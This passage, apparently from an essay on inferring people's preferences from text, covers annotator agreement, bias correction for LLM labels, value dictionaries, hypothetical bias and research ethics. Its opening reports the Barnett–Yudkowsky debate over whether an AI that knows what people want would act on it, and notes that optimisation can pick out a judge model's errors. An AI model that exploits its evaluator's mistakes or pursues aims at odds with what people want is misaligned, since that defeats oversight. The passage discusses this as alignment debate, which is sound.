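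Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the writers Barnett had in mind, replied that he had never expected this to be the hard part. He said a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn what people want even if nobody asked it to, because knowing this would help it predict their behaviour. He thinks nobody knows how to make the machine act on this knowledge. Similarly, people understand that natural selection favoured their ancestors for leaving descendants, but they still use contraception.

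Another objection to treating a model's judgements as the function Barnett describes is that a search for high-scoring plans can select the model's mistakes. A judge who misjudges one plan in a million is good enough for everyday advice. But a machine that searches a billion plans for the highest score will come across about a thousand that the judge gets wrong, and the plan it picks may well be one of them. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed about a quarter of the models' verdicts by retelling the story from another point of view, without looking for the wording that would produce the most errors.

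Barnett's side can answer that people's judgements also change with the wording, and that models keep improving. They can also point to Wen's assistant as a case where knowledge of what people want affected what a machine did, since its behaviour came from judgements already in a base model. Yudkowsky's side would say that the assistant did well on test questions, and that a system with quite different aims could have too.

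## Checking an inferred preference

There are four questions to ask about a preference that somebody has inferred from a text:

- Did the reader or program understand the text?
- Does the conclusion agree with what the person says when asked?
- Does it predict what the person will choose next?
- Does the person accept it, after thinking it over, as a description of what she wants?

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. For example, it is fair to infer from her post that the woman who turned down the job would rather have her father nearby than earn another 20,000 a year. But if a researcher called her, she might say that she had really stayed because she was afraid of moving.

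Suppose instead that she confirms the inference on the phone. Six months later, another firm offers her the same money in the same city and she accepts, although nothing about her father has changed. Her later choice conflicts with the inference she confirmed.

Or suppose a program correctly predicts that she will turn down every such offer for ten years. When she reads the program's summary of her, she says she stays because she feels guilty and would love to be rid of the guilt. The program can predict her choices, but she doesn't accept its account of what she wants. Deciding whether her choices or her objection should count takes a normative assumption.

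### Whether readers agree

Researchers usually check a reading by giving the same texts to several people and measuring how often they agree. Some agreement happens by chance, so they often report a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people each label 90 per cent of a set of posts "family first". If they assigned the label at random, they would agree on 82 per cent of the posts on average (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they agree on 85 per cent, kappa is 0.03 / 0.18, or about 0.17. If each had used the label for only half of the posts, chance agreement would be 50 per cent, and the same 85 per cent agreement would give a kappa of 0.70.

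Two evaluators compared Dutch residents' values for Liscio and colleagues, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.247. The researchers left out the 281 of 1,047 comparisons that the evaluators answered with "I do not know."

In *Taking a SEAT*, Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues (2025) gave five computer science students 50 of the written reasons from the same energy survey. The students marked the topic, tone, emotions, argument and values in each. They agreed fairly well about the topic (kappa 0.51), but hardly better than chance about values (kappa 0.01).

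This probably makes people look more different than they are. The students could choose among dozens of values and were told their labels should reflect their own perspectives. A team that met to settle its differences would get a higher kappa, but the meeting might only teach everyone the same convention, such as counting any mention of neighbours as "cooperation".

Dobrinoiu and colleagues then had a small language model predict which values each student would see in a text. Its average F1 was 0.22 with no information about the student, and 0.35 when it was given that student's labels for the topic, tone, emotions and argument of ten texts, including the one in question. So a value label depends partly on who did the labelling. The model did best with the student who knew most about theories of values, perhaps because that student labelled more consistently.

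Five students and 50 texts are too few to support much more than this, and even full agreement among the students wouldn't have shown what the residents meant.

### Correcting a program's labels

A million posts are too many to label by hand, so researchers have language models label them and then analyse the labels. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that random errors in the labels mainly make real relationships look weaker, while systematic errors push the results in a particular direction.

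Suppose half of the men and half of the women in a set of posts put family first. A program recognises this in 90 per cent of the women's cases but only 70 per cent of the men's, because more of the men write things like "the old man's not getting any younger". If it makes no other mistakes, it will report that 45 per cent of women and 35 per cent of men put family first, a gap that doesn't exist. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) shows the danger with a simulated drug study in which the true effect was 1.0. Labels with random errors reduced the estimate to about 0.62. Labels that were more accurate overall but had systematic errors led to worse mistakes, including making the drug look safer than it was.

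Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, correct for both kinds of error by having experts label a small random sample. Their method, design-based supervised learning, replaces each of the program's labels with a corrected one:

corrected label = g + (R / π) · (Y − g)

Here g is the program's label, 1 for "family first" and 0 for anything else, and Y is the expert's label. R is 1 if an expert has checked the post and 0 if not, and π is the probability that the post was in the sample. In the full method, g comes from a second program that learns from the experts' labels, but the arithmetic is the same.

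Suppose a program labels 4,000 of 10,000 posts "family first", and experts check a random 500, so π is 0.05 and R / π is 20 for a checked post:

| What happened to the post | Number of posts | Corrected label |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody checked it | 9,500 | Same as the program's |
| The expert agreed with the program | 430 | Same as the program's |
| The program had missed "family first" | 60 | 0 + 20 × (1 − 0) = 20 |
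| The program had wrongly put "family first" | 10 | 1 + 20 × (0 − 1) = −19 |

Each checked post represents 20 posts in the whole collection, which is why a label can be 20 even though that value makes no sense for a single post. The 60 misses add 1,200 to the program's total of 4,000 and the 10 false alarms subtract 200, giving 5,000. The corrected share is 50 per cent, ten percentage points higher than the program's, although the program was right about 86 per cent of the posts that the experts checked.

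The corrected figure has a margin of error of about 3.2 points either way. Using only the experts' 500 labels, the margin would be about 4.4 points, so the program's labels still make the estimate more precise. Correcting men's and women's posts separately would also remove the false gap between them, apart from sampling error.

In one simulation by Egami and colleagues, 95 per cent confidence intervals computed from labels that were 90 per cent accurate contained the true value only 40 per cent of the time. They also tested a correction method on real texts that a language model had classified as misinformation or not with 77.6 per cent accuracy. The intervals contained the true share of misinformation in 0.6 per cent of trials without correction, and in 96.2 per cent when the method used 100 expert labels.

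*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests that experts label 5 to 10 per cent of a collection of posts. They have to choose the posts at random, with known probabilities. If they check only the posts that look difficult, without knowing how likely each one was to be chosen, the calculations are no longer valid.

The method also assumes that the experts are right. If they disagree about values as much as the five students did, the correction only moves the program's answers closer to those of whichever experts did the checking.

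Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, found the problem across the social sciences. They had 18 language models redo 37 labelling tasks from published research, then tested 2,361 hypotheses with the labels. Even the best models led to wrong conclusions for about 31 per cent of the hypotheses. The risk was no lower for tasks on which human labellers agreed. Corrections like Egami's reduced false discoveries but raised the rate of missed real effects by up to 60 percentage points.

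They also showed that a researcher could easily cheat by picking from a handful of models and differently worded instructions. Doing so could have produced a false discovery for 94.4 per cent of the untrue hypotheses. Researchers who study preferences this way should therefore choose the model and the wording before they see any results.

### Essays and questionnaires

Researchers can check the values they infer from people's writing by giving the same people a questionnaire and comparing the results. Boyd, Wilson and colleagues (2015), in *Values in Words*, asked 767 people to write for at least six minutes about the values that guide their lives, and for another six about everything they had done in the past week. They also had them fill in the Schwartz Value Survey, a standard questionnaire that scores ten values, such as tradition, achievement and hedonism.

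A program found 16 themes in the essays about values by looking for words that tended to occur together. People who wrote more about religion tended to score higher for tradition, and those who wrote about honesty scored slightly higher for benevolence. But most of the links that Boyd and colleagues found explained only 1 to 4 per cent of the variation in the survey scores (correlations of 0.1 to 0.2).

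One participant wrote about being moral with everybody, earning money honestly and keeping a positive attitude, but scored highest on the survey for self-direction and hedonism. Boyd and colleagues use the case to argue that the survey misses what people care about. The essay could equally be the inaccurate measure, since people who have six minutes to describe their deepest values may describe the ones they would like to have.

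In *Development and validation of the Personal Values Dictionary* (2020), Ponizovskiy, Ardag and colleagues took a simpler approach. They listed more than 1,000 words associated with the survey's ten values and counted how often people used them. They developed and tested the list on Facebook updates, blogs, essays and books by 182,197 people. For seven of the ten values, the counts correlated with people's self-descriptions at between 0.1 and 0.4.

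To see what such figures mean, imagine picking two people at random and guessing from their writing which of them would score higher on the questionnaire. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, the guess is right this often:

| Correlation between text and questionnaire | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 53% |
| 0.2 | 56% |
| 0.4 | 63% |
| 0.7 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 86% |

All the correlations in both studies are well below 0.7, which would be high. The dictionary may be useful for comparing large groups, but it would be reckless to tell one woman what she values based on a correlation of 0.2.

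But questionnaires don't always agree closely with one another either. Ponizovskiy and colleagues mention an Estonian questionnaire, based on words from a dictionary, whose scales correlated with the Schwartz survey's at only 0.2 to 0.5, so 0.4 is respectable by comparison. They also describe a study of 799 Reddit users in which no single measure of a person's word use had a correlation above 0.18 with any value, but all the measures together explained 14 to 18 per cent of the variation, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.4.

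Counting words also misses what people take for granted. A woman whose father is healthy and lives next door may rate family above everything else on a questionnaire but hardly mention him online.

Boyd and colleagues argue that writing is a better guide than questionnaires to what people do. The themes in people's essays about values explained more of what they wrote about their week than their survey scores did. But this comparison favours the essays, because someone who likes to write about church will probably do so both in an essay about values and in an account of their week. A fairer test would compare the essays and the survey with a record that didn't depend on anybody's writing, such as church attendance.

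### Choices that cost something

Researchers often test their predictions on imaginary choices, as Bhatia and colleagues did with dilemmas from r/Advice, but people don't always do what they say they would. Economists call this difference hypothetical bias, and measure it by comparing what people say they would pay for something with what people pay when the money is real.

In 2001, John List and Craig Gallet pooled the results of such studies and found that people overstated what they would pay by a factor of about three on average. In 2005, James Murphy and colleagues analysed 28 studies and found a median ratio of 1.35. These figures conflict less than they appear to, because a few huge overstatements raise an average a lot but barely change a median.

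People have several reasons to overstate what they would pay. They don't have to hand over the money, a generous answer makes a good impression, and it is easy to forget what else the money would have to pay for. If the woman told a survey that she would give up 27,000 a year to stay near her father, a ratio of 1.35 would put the true figure at 20,000. But most of this research is about paying for goods, so the same ratio may not apply to job offers. The survey could even understate her preference for staying, since saying she would move to a new city takes less courage than moving.

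A real choice is a better test, but a program's success rate has to be compared with a baseline. If 70 per cent of people with such an offer turn it down, a program that always predicts "she'll stay" is right 70 per cent of the time. A program that reads everything she has posted and is right 72 per cent of the time is barely better. In a test of 200 people, the margin of error is about six points, so the two-point difference may be due to chance.

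The easiest test for a program is whether it does better than always guessing the most common answer. It should also do better than a program that knows only the salary and the distance, and one that knows only the person's age and sex. The hardest test is whether it does better than the person's own forecast. If she can say in a sentence what she will probably do, and is right more often than the program, there is little point in having it read her posts.

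The test should include people from outside the forum that supplied the text. Someone who asks r/Advice about a job offer is almost always undecided, while many people with similar offers know their answer at once. A program trained on the forum might therefore predict that everyone will struggle to decide. It could do well on new posts from the same forum and badly on everyone else, so researchers should report the two results separately. The test should also use choices made after the language model's training data ends, because the model may otherwise have seen the outcome.

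### Showing people the inference

A person can also look at what a program has concluded about her and say whether it is right. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) ran two experiments with preregistered hypotheses to test whether this helps. In one, 450 people chose between actions in everyday moral dilemmas, and in the other, 449 chose between films.

The researchers start from the problem that two options differ in too many ways to tell which difference explains a choice. Someone who picks Brown University over Penn State may want small classes, but the choice also fits a preference for names earlier in the alphabet. A typical program describes each option with thousands of numbers (4,096 in this case) and has no basis for choosing between the two explanations.

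Wojtowicz and colleagues therefore used a language model to suggest reasons for choosing each option in many pairs and to condense those reasons into ten named dimensions. For films, the dimensions included emotional depth, humour and suspense. Another step finds the combination of the 4,096 numbers that corresponds to each name. The program then has to explain a person's choices by how much weight she gives to ten things that people might plausibly care about.

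Each participant made 20 choices. Some only chose. Others also saw three of the program's inferences after each choice and could correct them, either by keeping or removing each one or by moving it along a five-step scale that for films ran from "skip" to "love". Nobody wrote anything in their own words. The researchers measured accuracy by predicting each choice from the person's other choices:

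| Change | Accuracy on dilemmas | Accuracy on films |
|---|---|---|
| Ten named dimensions instead of ten random ones | +8.1 points | +6.8 points |
| Adding keep-or-remove corrections | +4.5 points | −0.7 points |
| Adding corrections on the five-step scale | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

The −0.7 is too small to distinguish from zero. Yet the people who had kept or removed inferences about their taste in films clearly preferred the summary that reflected those corrections, by 1.07 on a six-point scale centred on zero. They also rated its predictions as more accurate. So people can prefer a description of themselves that predicts their choices no better than the alternative.

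One reason for the participants' preference may be that they recognised their own corrections. Someone who has just told a program that she doesn't love action films will prefer the summary that leaves them out. Caution is also needed because Wojtowicz and colleagues later recalculated the accuracy figures with better settings, while the participants had judged summaries that used the original settings.

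Participants in the experiments gave their opinion of the summaries after only minutes of reflection, and none had to live with a choice. Both limits matter for the woman who turned down the job. In the dilemmas, participants judged which action was more ethical or understandable, not which they preferred. In the film experiment, they did express a preference, but they didn't have to watch the film.

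The researchers also elicited all of the data from participants. A forum post usually describes one choice, and its writer isn't there to correct the program. Still, some of the method would carry over. A program could find the named dimensions in thousands of old dilemmas from r/Advice, which would stop it from attributing a decision to irrelevant details. In the experiments, corrections helped most when the program had seen only a few choices, and with a forum post it has seen one. If the woman agreed to take part, she could read three statements (that she wants to be near her father, cares little about money and dislikes change) and strike out the one about money.

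### A study of real job offers

Nobody seems to have asked all four questions about the same people. A study that did so could recruit 1,000 people who have a job offer in another city and haven't yet replied. Half would be people who had posted about the offer on a forum, and half would come from somewhere else, such as recruitment agencies. It could then go like this:

1. The forum users let the researchers use what they had already written. The others write a short account of the offer, which is elicited text and needs separate analysis.
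2. Two people label a random sample of the accounts, and the writers check those labels.
3. Everyone fills in a short questionnaire about what matters to them and forecasts their own decision.
4. The program lists each person's options, infers her preferences and predicts her decision. The researchers lodge these predictions with somebody independent before the deadline for replying to the offer.
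5. After the deadline, participants show the letter in which they accepted or refused.
6. A month later, and again after a year, they read the program's summary of what they wanted and correct it.

With 500 people in each group, the margin of error on the program's success rate would be about four percentage points. The researchers would compare that rate with the success rates of the simpler predictions and the participants' own forecasts. Participants shouldn't see the program's predictions before deciding, because the predictions might influence their choices.

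At the last step, participants should also see a summary written for somebody else, without knowing which is which, because almost anyone would accept a summary as general as "she cares about her family but also wants to get on in her career". If people accept the wrong summary as readily as their own, their approval doesn't show that their own is accurate. Asking again later would show whether they still agree with the summary once they know how things turned out, although some will have changed what they want in the meantime.

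The woman's post is public, but she wrote it for people who might offer sympathy, and she may not want a program to analyse it. The researchers should get the moderators' permission before contacting anyone, and then each person's permission before a program reads their posts. Each person should be able to withdraw later and have the researchers delete both the posts and whatever the program inferred from them.

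The inferences need more protection than the posts. An employer who learned that she would give up almost anything to stay near her father would have little reason to offer her a rise. Researchers should store the inferences separately from names and usernames, and they shouldn't publish her exact words, because someone could search for a sentence and find her account and everything else she has written there.

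Her father and sister haven't agreed to anything. The researchers can't study her decision without learning something about them, but they can remove identifying details and keep the program from inferring what either of them wants.

Researchers studying a hundred thousand old posts can't get permission from every writer, since many of the accounts are inactive. They can leave out posts that the writers have deleted, and report totals instead of profiles of individuals. Researchers studying job offers can ask for permission, but some people will refuse. Those who care most about privacy may well want different things from those who agree, and the researchers would have no right to check by reading the posts of people who refused.
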